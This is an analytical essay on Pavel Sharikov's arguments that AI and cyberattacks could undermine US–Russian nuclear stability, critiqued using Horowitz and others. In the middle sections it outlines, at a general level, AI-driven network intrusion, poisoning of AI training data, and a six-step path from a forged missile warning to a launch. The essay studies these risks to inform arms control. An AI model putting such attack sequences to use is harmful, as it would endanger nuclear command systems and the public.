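# Pavel Sharikov on military AI and strategic stability between the United States and Russia

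## Sharikov, his writings and the terms they use

Pavel Sharikov is a Russian political scientist who works on American politics and information security. In 2018 and 2019 he argued that artificial intelligence combined with cyberattacks could upset the nuclear balance between the United States and Russia, and that the two governments should put both on the arms-control agenda. He uses "cyberattack" to mean an attempt to damage or destroy an opponent's computer network. Russia and the United States have the world's largest stocks of nuclear weapons, and the treaties that limited those stocks were coming to an end when he wrote.

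Sharikov came to AI late, after some sixteen years of work on American politics and cyber weapons, and it takes up a small part of his writing. Much of what he writes about AI is an older argument about cyber weapons with AI added.

### Career

Sharikov worked as a reporter for Russian news agencies before turning to research. In 2002 he joined the Institute for US and Canadian Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISKRAN) in Moscow, which Georgy Arbatov founded in 1967 to study the United States for the Soviet leadership. He earned a degree in international relations in 2005, defended a dissertation on American cybersecurity policy in 2009, and completed a master's degree in legal informatics in 2012. His book *Information security in a multipolar world* came out in 2015. He ran ISKRAN's Center for Applied Research from 2011 to 2019 and also taught at Moscow State University.

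Sharikov has been a visiting researcher in the United States, at the University of Maryland in 2005 and 2019–2020 and at George Washington University in 2008. According to the EastWest Institute's profile *Pavel Sharikov*, he has also served as an expert for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank set up by the Russian state, and for the Valdai Discussion Club, best known for its yearly meeting with Vladimir Putin. Both organizations are close to the Russian government, but he is not its spokesman. While at Maryland, he published a description of Russia as an "imitational democracy" and wrote that it has no political competition.

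He left ISKRAN in 2021. The Institute of Europe, part of the same Academy, now lists him as a leading researcher in its department of European integration studies. (The Wilson Center's outdated profile, *Pavel Sharikov*, still places him at ISKRAN.) He has since turned to relations between the United States and the European Union, the subject of his monograph *Отношения США и ЕС в начале XXI века* (2025). In *Specifics of US-EU Cooperation amid Strategic Competition with China* (2025), he treats technology mainly as something that Washington and Brussels try to keep from the Chinese military. Neither work is about military AI.

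### The writings

The relevant texts date from 2013 to 2020, and most of them deal only with cyber weapons. The first, a 2013 article for RIAC, is about information deterrence, the idea that a state might prevent attacks made through computer networks by threatening to respond to them.

A year later, some months after Russia annexed Crimea, Sharikov (2014) published *Russian-American Confrontation in the Age of the Internet*, a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He expected information to play a key part in any new confrontation between the two countries, both as propaganda and as cyber weapons. Governments, armies and private people were spreading propaganda through social networks. Russia had responded with new rules for the internet, which Western leaders criticised, and Sharikov feared that such steps were building a "digital iron curtain". Cyber weapons,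 he wrote, cost far less than nuclear weapons or missiles, and people with an ordinary engineering degree can make them from openly sold technology. Because the whole world uses the same technical standards, anyone can launch or suffer a cyber attack, including groups that are not states.

That is a fair description of ordinary criminal hacking. It fits an attack on a guarded military network much less well, because the attacker needs detailed intelligence about the particular system and often months of preparation. The difference matters for everything Sharikov later wrote about nuclear forces, which are clearly guarded systems. Near its end, the commentary also contains a flat statement, without supporting argument, that deterrence does not apply to information or cyber weapons. It contains no mention of AI.

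In 2017 Sharikov and Greg Austin, a specialist on cyber policy, published "Pre-emption is victory", an article on nuclear instability in the information age, in the *Nonproliferation Review*. That year Sharikov also contributed to a policy brief on cybersecurity that RIAC issued with the EastWest Institute, a New York organisation that brought Russian and American experts together for unofficial talks.

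Sharikov began writing about AI in 2018. In *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons*, a six-page article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sharikov (2018) asked how military AI alters the classic model of nuclear stability, for instance by giving hackers more targets. He also published an article that year in the Russian journal *Communications. Media. Design*. The EastWest Institute later published a condensed version of the *Bulletin* article as *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*. This version is undated, but in it Sharikov mentions the American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and calls the Pentagon's AI strategy "recently published". The Pentagon released its summary of that strategy in February 2019, and the Arabic translation on the site Noon Post is dated 8 June 2019, so the condensed version dates from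 the first half of that year.

The last two texts in the series, both from 2020, do not discuss AI. One is an article for the Valdai Club with proposals on cyber arms control, and the other is a long working paper on Russian and American information policy, which Sharikov wrote at Maryland. His latest traceable writing on AI is from 2019. The Institute of Europe's list of his major publications has one title on the subject, the *Bulletin* article, but the list is a selection from more than eighty works, so a later piece in a Russian journal may well exist.

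### Strategic stability, mutual assured destruction, and command and control

When Sharikov writes that AI could be destabilising, he means it could weaken strategic stability, a relation between nuclear powers in which neither has reason to strike first. The definition he uses goes back to June 1990, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement on future arms talks. They pledged to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike through weapons able to survive an attack and a suitable relationship between offensive forces and defences.

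A hypothetical example shows why the survival of missiles matters more than their number. Two countries each have a hundred missiles with three warheads apiece, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. The country that strikes first can fire forty missiles, sending 120 warheads against the other's hundred silos, and still have sixty missiles left. Although the two forces are equal, each government has a reason to strike first and knows that its rival does too. That reason would disappear if the missiles were on submarines that nobody could find.

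Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. It is the usual explanation of why the Cold War powers did not attack each other. Under MAD, a defence can be more dangerous than a weapon. Even a defence that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, and a government that trusts it may be tempted to strike first. The two powers therefore limited their defences against ballistic missiles in the 1972 ABM Treaty, which remained in force until 2002. The EastWest Institute text describes the treaty as a decision to accept mutual vulnerability for the sake of strategic stability, and Sharikov uses it as a precedent when he discusses AI.

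The ability to strike back remains central in newer work. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, tentatively concludes that the more confidence nuclear states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. This suggests that AI's effect on stability depends heavily on how secure a country already feels.

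Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023), comparing American and Russian debates in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, define strategic stability more loosely, as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. Under that definition, anything that makes a conventional war more likely is destabilising, whereas the narrower one requires a development to give somebody a reason to launch nuclear weapons first. Sharikov does not always distinguish between the two. In the EastWest Institute version, he moves within a few lines from the hacking of banks and hospital records to the balance of nuclear power, although the hacking of hospital records affects strategic stability only in the loose sense, if at all.

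Nuclear command and control is the part of a nuclear arsenal that a cyberattack could plausibly reach. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links used to warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers judge whether the signal is real, a political leader decides how to respond, and coded orders go out to the crews. All of this has to happen in less than the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The system must deliver every real order and block every false one. MAD depends on it as much as on the missiles, because a submarine that survives an attack but never receives its orders deters nobody. An attacker who could cut or corrupt the links might get some of the benefit of a first strike without hitting any missile silos. Sharikov concedes that there is "no definite proof" that such systems are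 open to cyberattack. He infers that they are vulnerable from the fact that they are digital.

### Cybersecurity and information security

*Alternative Approaches to Information-Age Dilemmas* (Sharikov 2020), a Maryland working paper, is about the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over what they would be protecting. It is the fullest statement in English of Sharikov's views on information policy.

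American officials speak of cybersecurity. According to Sharikov, they want fast and reliable internet access, protection for free speech, and no unauthorised entry into data, devices or networks. Russian officials speak of information security, which covers the content of information as well as the equipment that carries it. Both governments treat a virus in a power station as a security matter, but Russian officials also treat opinions as one. They think the state should be able to control what information people produce, spread and store.

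False news is an example of the difference between American and Russian terms. Suppose somebody posts an invented story about a government minister on a website. In American terms this is not a breach of cybersecurity, because no one has broken into anything and every network is working. In Russia the story falls under a 2019 law, nicknamed the "Fake News Act", which lets the government fine the source and block the website without going to court. Sharikov notes that the traditional media, which the state owns or controls, do not count as possible sources of fake news. He thinks the law's purpose is political, to make the internet look less trustworthy than state television.

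The response to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that posted under false names during the 2016 presidential election, shows the same contrast from the American side. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the affair, charged people with faking identities to place political advertisements, which American law forbids foreigners to pay for. Sharikov points out that Mueller did not charge anyone over what the posts contained, because the American government has no right to limit self-expression.

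Sharikov traces the gap to political culture. He contrasts an individualistic American tradition, in which information belongs to citizens and companies much as other property does, with a collectivist Russian one, in which the government treats information as a state asset. He dates the dispute to the late 1990s. In 1998 the United States created ICANN, the non-profit corporation that assigns internet names and numbers. Russia saw this as an attempt to control cyberspace and took the matter to the United Nations. He writes that for twenty years many countries supported Russia's resolutions there but the United States and Europe did not. However, the General Assembly adopted the first of those resolutions without a vote, and the United States co-sponsored the 2010 resolution.

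The cultural explanation is the weaker part of the paper, and Sharikov himself provides some of the best evidence against it. Russia's first information security doctrine, in 2000, put the interests of the individual ahead of those of the state and did not contain the word "internet". The 2016 doctrine put national interests first and treated foreign influence on the young as a threat to traditional values. A political culture is unlikely to change that much in sixteen years. The government's situation did change, by his account, with uprisings in neighbouring countries, protests at home when Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and Western criticism over Ukraine from 2014. The government's fear for its own survival explains the shift at least as well as a collectivist tradition does. Sharikov also acknowledges that the contrast is one of degree, since democracies ban some content and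 authoritarian states worry about hackers too.

Sharikov's explanation of why the two governments misunderstand each other does not depend on the cultural theory and is more convincing. Each side accuses the other of interfering in its politics, but the accusations concern different things. In February 2018 a commission of the upper house of the Russian parliament reported on ten forms of foreign interference, including non-governmental organisations, education, the media, and efforts to compromise the Orthodox Church. The American complaint concerned the theft of emails from the Democratic Party's server, their publication through WikiLeaks, slanted coverage by the state broadcaster RT, and illegal advertising. Washington regards funding for civil society abroad as help for democracy, while Moscow regards it as an attack. Neither admits wrongdoing. When the head of the Russian security service,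 Alexander Bortnikov, told the director of the CIA that Russia was not meddling and that America was doing the same in Russia, Americans dismissed it as posturing. Sharikov reads the remark as a hint that the two sides might deal with the problem on equal terms. Donald Trump and Putin agreed in 2017 to work towards a pact against election meddling, but the working group for it was never set up.

Sharikov thinks that this could end in a military response, and he cites nuclear doctrine in support. In 2017 the United States declared its election systems critical infrastructure. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it might consider a nuclear reply to a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack" on civilians or infrastructure. Russia's nuclear policy of June 2020, as he summarises it, allows for nuclear use after an attack that threatens the country's sovereignty and integrity, and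 many Russian officials claim that American information policy is such a threat. This last point is weaker than he suggests, because hostile broadcasting does not meet the policy's main test for nuclear use after an attack without weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 that test was aggression with conventional weapons that put the very existence of the state in danger. Only in November 2024 did Moscow lower it to aggression with conventional weapons that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity.

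One of his remedies is plainer language. He argues that much of what American journalists call Russian cyberattacks on elections was propaganda, because the people behind it used social media openly, if dishonestly, and did not break into any systems. He would also treat spying on a candidate (which both countries do routinely), publishing the stolen material, and tampering with the vote as three separate things. The wider Russian definition would still be an obstacle. An agreement can cover only what both governments regard as their responsibility, so the narrower American view of that responsibility would largely determine its scope.

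## How military AI could start or widen a crisis

In the *Bulletin* article, Sharikov breaks a cyber threat into four elements: the source of the attack, the means, the target and the defence. He looks at what AI changes in each. AI changes the means most, and much of what he writes about sources and targets would also apply to cyber weapons without AI.

### The four elements of the threat

Sharikov reasons that an AI attack would most likely come from the United States, China, Russia or one of their close allies, because those three countries are working hardest on military AI. He adds that a lively commercial AI industry does not by itself give a country anything it could use in an attack. His list of likely attackers is hard to reconcile with his earlier warning that individual hackers and non-state groups can easily get the means of cyberattack, and with his worst nuclear scenario, which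 depends on such a group. The list is a good guide only if AI attacks are too hard for others to mount, and in that case a terrorist group should not be the main worry.

Sharikov describes several means of attack. Very large computers could briefly devote enormous power to disrupting a strategic military target. Software agents could remember what they found while scouting a network and use it to plan a way further in. Swarms of them could cooperate without a central controller, so the defender would have no single point to shut down. Sharikov thinks such programs could replace human hackers, repairing their own faults while searching for faults in an adversary's systems. He points to a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a sign of what is coming. A skilled human team could do most of this too, so AI mainly adds speed and scale. That helps most against systems an attacker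 can reach and probe repeatedly, and a closed military network offers fewer chances to do so.

In general, Sharikov worries most about attacks on civilian infrastructure. Private companies own much of it, so the government cannot easily secure it. An attacker could use AI and large amounts of data to find the weakest installation or the worst moment for it to fail. He also claims that machine learning has created more targets, and gives banks, flight tracking, hospital records and the programs that run nuclear reactors as examples. But these all depended on computers long before machine learning became common, so they support his older argument about cyber weapons instead. A better example would have been the learning system itself, because an attacker can cause errors in it by corrupting the data it learns from. Horowitz lists this "poisoning" among the ways an algorithm in a nuclear system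 could fail.

Sharikov argues that defences must keep changing because attacks do, and that a defence against an autonomous attacking program must be able to learn as well. He explains why in his other 2018 article, *Political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Older security tools compare incoming code with known malicious code, so a hacker who alters a few lines can get past them. Tools that learn look for unusual behaviour in the network and may catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

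### Six military uses and the question of autonomous weapons

That second article also lists six military uses of AI. Sharikov took the list from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), which Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas wrote for the US Congress. Sharikov says little about how any of the six would affect a crisis, so the last column of the table below is an inference.

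| Use | What AI does, in Sharikov's account | Possible part in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Analyses more data than people can | Finding missiles meant to survive a first strike |
| Logistics | Diagnoses faults and makes some repairs remotely | Little |
| Cyberspace | Finds weaknesses in software, or fixes them | Intrusion into command networks |
| Command and control | Helps combine reports from all forces into one picture | A wrong picture, or a hasty decision based on it |
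| Autonomous vehicles | Scout, carry supplies or attack | Accidents and hijacking near a rival's forces |
| Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) | Select and attack targets without further human action | An attack that no commander intended |

Intelligence is the military use of AI that bears most directly on strategic stability, but Sharikov presents it only as a way to make better decisions. Horowitz describes how drones and algorithms might track truck-mounted missiles almost in real time, and how sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain might report passing submarines. A government that thought an enemy could find the missiles it expected to survive an attack would have a reason to fire them early, even if nobody had hacked anything and no machine had made a decision. Horowitz doubts that this danger is close, because the trucks would move before a strike arrived,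 and watching the oceans would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. Still, the general idea was available to Sharikov, since Lohn and Geist (2018) had argued in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, published in the same *Bulletin* months earlier, that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling the weapons.

Sharikov calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) the "most dangerous application" and, a few lines later, says the same of relying on decisions that machines have learned to make. These claims are compatible because LAWS also rely on machine decisions, at the lowest level of a war. A drone that picks the wrong target may start a clash, but relying on machines at the strategic level is a greater danger to nuclear stability because their bad advice could reach a president.

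Sharikov quotes Hoadley and Lucas as saying that the Pentagon had put off developing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) indefinitely on moral grounds, and that regulations codified this. That was half right at the time. In March 2019 the Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that the United States was not developing LAWS, and that none had therefore gone through the Pentagon's senior review. But that review is a way of approving such weapons, and no rule banned them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them. Officials have not confirmed whether the United States is doing so. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must operate the weapon. In an urgent case the deputy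 secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

Washington has since moved far from the restraint Sharikov described. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 5 June President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and about $54 billion was requested for it for the 2027 budget year. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is to be ready for initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Much of this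 money and effort will go to drones that people still control, so it does not prove that the United States is building LAWS, but it does make "delayed indefinitely" a misleading description of current policy.

The difference between the two kinds of weapon is small anyway. According to a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy keep a person involved. A government could drop such a policy during a crisis, and its rival might not notice.

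Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so the self-directing programs Sharikov fears fall outside the main American rule on autonomy in weapons.

### Fast decisions and hijacked weapons

Sharikov describes three ways a crisis could escalate but doesn't clearly separate them. A machine could make a bad decision too quickly, an intruder could take over a weapon that people control, or false signals could lead a government to launch nuclear missiles. Human control is a good remedy for a machine's bad decision. It does much less against an intruder who has seized the controls, and false signals would deceive the people in charge.

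Sharikov writes in one sentence that AI may choose a course that escalates the conflict in a crisis that calls for speed, but he does not explain why. Horowitz offers two mechanisms, one of which is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz sees the same bias in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with deadly results.

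The other mechanism could operate even if AI were kept out of nuclear weapons systems. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they have had time to think. They might then leave less time to discover a mistake by adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, or by giving field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

Reluctance to rely on AI limits both risks. Leaders generally want to keep nuclear decisions in their own hands, and Hoadley and Lucas reported that some Russian officers and arms manufacturers distrusted AI for battlefield decisions. Sharikov's own evidence of AI inside a nuclear force is slight. It comes from an undated entry in the Russian Military Encyclopedia, which he translates in an endnote. According to the entry, the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles,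 use AI to support decisions. The entry emphasizes expert systems for diagnosis, an older kind of AI that applies stored knowledge to specialist problems, which is very different from software that recommends a launch.

Delegates at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons broadly agreed that human intelligence should remain the key decision maker on the battlefield. Sharikov replies that this would not solve every problem, because an adversary could still hack and misuse a weapon under human control. He is right, and the risk is hard to avoid because a remotely operated weapon needs a link to its operator, which an enemy can jam or perhaps take over. Removing the link makes the weapon harder to hijack from outside but also removes human control. Armies already have a strong reason to choose autonomy, since jamming disables most present-day drones. CSIS judges that no country has yet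 fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U.

A hijacked weapon could widen a crisis if the victim blamed its owner and struck back before anyone had established who was responsible. This argument is about cyber weapons, though, because people could also hijack a remotely controlled missile launcher that has no AI.

### From a false signal to a launch

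In the worst case the *Bulletin* article describes, someone deceives the computers in nuclear command and control or sends false signals, and Russia or the United States launches a nuclear attack based on false data. Sharikov thinks neither government would want to cause this but that a third party might, and he names Al Qaeda as an example. His brief account leaves out the steps between the intrusion and the launch, which would run roughly as follows.

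1. **The intrusion.** A group gets into a network that carries warnings of missile attack. Such networks are largely closed, so it would probably need inside help and long preparation. Technical defences could stop it here.
2. **The forgery.** The group inserts data that look like a missile attack. It has to know what a real attack would look like on that particular system, including a believable number of missiles on believable paths.
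3. **The second sensor.** Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars should pick up the missiles some minutes later. If the radars show nothing, the alarm is suspect. To get past this check, the group must falsify two different systems so that they agree.
4. **The duty officers.** People judge whether the warning is real before it goes higher. They can report a malfunction, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system showed an American attack that was not happening.
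5. **The political leader.** He or she has a few minutes to choose between firing at once and waiting to see whether anything lands. Waiting is easier for a leader who is sure that enough weapons would survive.
6. **The order.** Missile crews check that the order is genuine. It is, so this check is no help, and nobody can call the missiles back.

A single working check is enough to stop the group, so a launch is unlikely in calm times. In a severe crisis the later checks would be weaker, because officers and leaders would already be expecting an attack.

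The sequence does not require AI. In Sharikov's account the attacker uses AI, which could help with the intrusion and the forgery. Horowitz is more concerned with AI in the defender's warning system. Because there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train an algorithm on simulated ones, and it might fail when something unfamiliar appeared. Adversaries or third parties might also hack it or feed it false inputs. If commanders trusted it fully, they might cut the number of watch officers, or keep officers who no longer questioned it. Either would weaken the human check that worked in 1983. Sharikov misses this danger because he writes little about early warning. He refers to "false signals" and "false data" but does not discuss the satellites, the radars or the people who interpret them.

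Sharikov also rules out the two governments too quickly as sources of a false alarm. Neither may want one, but each has reasons to enter the other's networks, either to spy or to prepare for a war. A defender who found such an intrusion during a crisis could easily take it for the start of an attack. The risk is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. Horowitz points out that even a purely conventional conflict could then endanger the nuclear forces.

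### The Dead Hand

Sharikov thinks it unlikely that any country now has a doomsday device, but he describes the Soviet Dead Hand, officially called Perimeter, when discussing the means of attack. This semi-automated system, housed in a deep bunker in the Urals, could in theory have let the Russian military strike back after an attack had killed the leadership. He cites Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped install its communications and later revealed its existence. Yarynich thought it was stupid to keep the system secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

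The Dead Hand is an odd example for an article on AI cyberattack, because it was built to retaliate and did not use AI. According to most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If there was no reply, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Sharikov writes of it in the past tense, although the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it was still in service.

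The system would have been more useful to Sharikov as an example of the danger of false signals, but he does not make that connection. As described, it would activate if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and Moscow went silent. An intruder who could forge those signs and cut communications could therefore activate it, leaving only the local commanders to stop a launch. In ordinary circumstances, the system could also make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain even after his own death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

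### How strong the case is

Sharikov grew more confident between the two versions of his argument, without new evidence. In the *Bulletin* he said only that, despite the lack of evidence, one should never exclude a cyberattack on nuclear military facilities. In the EastWest Institute version he added the inference that these facilities are vulnerable because they are digital, which supports very little. Any large digital system probably has flaws, but outsiders may not be able to reach them, or to forge a convincing attack if they do. The lack of public evidence is also only weak evidence that the facilities are secure, since governments would keep a successful intrusion secret.

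The best support for his worry comes from accidents. In November 1979 an exercise scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false alarms. These cases, like Petrov's, involved no attacker, but they show that false data can get into warning systems, so at least that part of the scenario is not speculative. People or other sensors caught the error each time, so the important question about AI is whether it makes those checks better or worse.

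Horowitz thinks military AI could raise or lower the risk of a crisis, depending on how closely users' trust in a system matches its real quality. People tend to expect too much of a new technology, and automation bias is most dangerous then. After some failures they may trust it too little, and a military might ignore a good algorithm that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, trust matches performance more closely and the risk falls. An algorithm that recognised a launch faster would also give a leader more time to think. Sharikov does not consider any such benefit, though his description of cyber defences that learn suggests that a tool for detecting unusual behaviour in a network might catch an intruder at the first step.

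Horowitz adds that autocrats may be drawn to automation because they distrust their own soldiers. This and his point about confidence in second-strike forces make dangerous uses more likely in Russia than in the United States. He cites Russia's interest in weapons such as Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and links that interest to its sense of being weaker in conventional forces. He admits that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too recent to support even a weak empirical claim. His model is more carefully reasoned than Sharikov's, but it also has little evidence behind it.

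It is easier to establish what governments have promised than what they have built. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz names the United States, China, Britain and France as examples. The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid the American military to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. The draft does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill had proposed.

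These promises address machines that decide to launch on their own. They do not protect against false signals, because a president who orders a launch after seeing forged data has still kept the promise. A rule against that danger would also have to cover the warning system, for instance by requiring a person and a second, independent sensor to confirm any alarm an algorithm raises.

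## Deterrence and the arms race when weapons cannot be counted or shown

Sharikov has doubted since his 2013 RIAC article that deterrence can prevent a crisis involving cyber weapons. The article does not mention AI. He concedes that cyber weapons are not strategic arms in the Cold War sense, which meant nuclear weapons on delivery vehicles of intercontinental range. (The English text mistakenly gives that range as "under 5,500 km" instead of "over".) But he argues that they could disable strategic targets, and far more cheaply than the other new threats to stability he lists, such as missile defence, space weapons and long-range precision weapons.

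### Unacceptable damage

In the Cold War a threat counted as strategic if it could inflict "unacceptable damage", meaning losses so great that no government would risk them for any gain. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, quantified this, partly to control his budget. His office estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 percent but destroy only about one percent more of the industry. McNamara could therefore tell the armed services that they had enough weapons.

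Sharikov puts the threshold at a third of the population and half of the economic infrastructure, but thinks stability could fail at much smaller losses. He writes that a successful cyberattack on command and communications would leave the armed forces "blind", and he already worries about civilian networks too.

Sharikov is right that an attack on military command networks could undermine stability, though the threshold of unacceptable damage has little to do with it. McNamara's threshold was an estimate of how much a retaliatory strike had to destroy to deter an attacker. An attack on command networks could undermine stability without killing anyone, and the networks would need to stay down only until the attacker's missiles arrived. The civilian part of his argument is weaker, because a blackout would leave the victim's missiles working.

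### Four differences from nuclear deterrence

In his Valdai article, *Information Threats and Arms Control*, Sharikov (2020) gives four reasons why nuclear deterrence does not carry over to cyber weapons. He adds that most analysts think deterrence works badly or not at all in this field. Three of the reasons also appear in the 2018 *Bulletin* article, but he applies only one of them, parity, to AI.

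| Difference | Nuclear weapons | Cyber weapons | In the 2018 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Deterrence aims to prevent any attack | Attacks happen all the time, by some estimates millions a day | Absent |
| Demonstration | Tests and inspections show that retaliation would work | Showing a weapon lets the enemy find a remedy | Argued for cyber weapons |
| Attribution | Only the two states' own forces could attack | Proxies and non-state groups can attack too | Argued for cyber weapons |
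| Parity | Both sides can count warheads and launchers | Nobody knows how to establish it | Argued for AI |

The point about the frequency of cyberattacks rests on an uneven comparison. Nuclear deterrence never stopped spying or proxy wars, and nearly all daily cyberattacks are comparable to these. A fairer test would consider only cyberattacks destructive enough to be acts of war. Sharikov notes that, for all the American accusations against Russia, none had crossed that threshold by 2020. Deterrence may have helped prevent the most destructive attacks even though it failed to stop lesser ones.

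In 2018, US Cyber Command responded to the constant attacks with a policy of "persistent engagement", which means working against hostile hackers continuously, often inside foreign networks, rather than counting on threats of retaliation to restrain them. Sharikov mistakenly describes persistent engagement as a long campaign by America's enemies against the United States, and so misses how far Washington had already stopped relying on deterrence in cyberspace.

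Sharikov wrote in 2018 that tracing a cyberattack can be almost impossible. That was too strong even then. In July 2018 American prosecutors indicted twelve named officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over the theft of the Democratic Party's emails. But the indictment came about two years after the theft, and a president facing a missile warning has only minutes. Sharikov does not consider that AI might make attribution harder by removing the clues that human hackers leave, such as their working hours and their mistakes in a foreign language. Nor does he consider that the list of suspects would be short if, as he supposes, only three countries and their allies can mount an AI attack.

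### Parity without a unit

Sharikov writes in the *Bulletin* that there are "hardly any indicators" for comparing AI capabilities. Warheads are much easier to count because they are physical objects that belong to a state, and inspectors can check how many a missile carries. The New START treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Even that figure depended on a convention, because the treaty counted a heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Negotiators had to invent that unit, so they could in principle invent one for AI.

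Still, every obvious candidate has serious problems. Suppose one country has 100,000 advanced chips and its rival has 50,000. Under an agreement based on chips, the first country would count as twice as strong. If the rival's engineers then find a method that needs a third of the computing power, the rival pulls ahead without buying anything, and nobody outside the laboratory can see it happen. Chips can also switch within a day from running a translation service to searching for software flaws. Engineers can copy a finished program in minutes, which nobody can do with a warhead.

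Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. This is too sweeping for commercial models, which outsiders regularly test, but about right for secret military systems.

Sharikov adds that vulnerabilities are unequal too. A country that depends more on networks has more to lose, so two countries with equal capabilities would not face equal danger.

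Deterrence does not require parity, so none of this shows that it fails. China deterred two much larger nuclear powers for decades with a few hundred warheads at most, since neither could be sure of destroying them all. Parity matters more for treaties, because governments rarely sign agreements that would keep them behind. Sharikov's best argument about AI therefore applies mainly to arms control.

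### A race for better information

Citing Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, Sharikov calls cyberdeterrence "nearly unfeasible". He concludes that the AI arms race is about superiority in gathering and analysing information and in making decisions. A military that learns more and acts sooner gains an advantage even if its arsenal is no larger.

Sharikov had already expressed part of this idea in 2013, when he wrote that an advantage in cyber weapons lasts only until the enemy finds the flaw they exploit or builds something better, so both sides have to keep innovating. His example of an offensive weapon was PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden had just exposed. PRISM fits the idea of a race for information rather well, although it damages no networks and does not meet his later definition of a cyberattack.

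Such a race has no obvious stopping point, though Sharikov does not say so. McNamara could call 400 warheads enough because he was measuring the damage they would do, and beyond that number more warheads would have added little. An information advantage exists only in comparison with a rival, so no amount of it is ever enough. The danger is still limited, because a government that cannot locate an enemy's submarines has to fear them, however much else it knows about them.

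According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications. Sharikov is referring to military applications when he says that a race "may have already begun".

His evidence in 2018 was mostly American. The Pentagon had just announced its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had 592 projects that involved some form of AI. That figure illustrates the counting problem, because a program that schedules truck repairs adds as much to it as one that picks targets. On China, he relied partly on the analyst Elsa Kania and described a military more interested in drone swarms and tactical uses than in basic research. On Russia, he had little beyond the Military Encyclopedia entry, and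 he admitted that its practical meaning was unclear.

The American position has since become far more explicit. The Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a larger office in 2022. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and centres on seven "pace-setting projects". AFCEA, an association for military communications, lists the projects, which include Swarm Forge and Agent Network. Singh found the phrase "In the AI arms race" on the strategy's fifth page, in an instruction about system architecture. American procurement was by then based on the assumption of an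 arms race, which Sharikov had presented as a possibility.

According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and also ordered at least monthly reports on how fast the projects put AI into use. Those reports will measure the Pentagon's own pace, but they cannot show whether it is ahead of anyone else.

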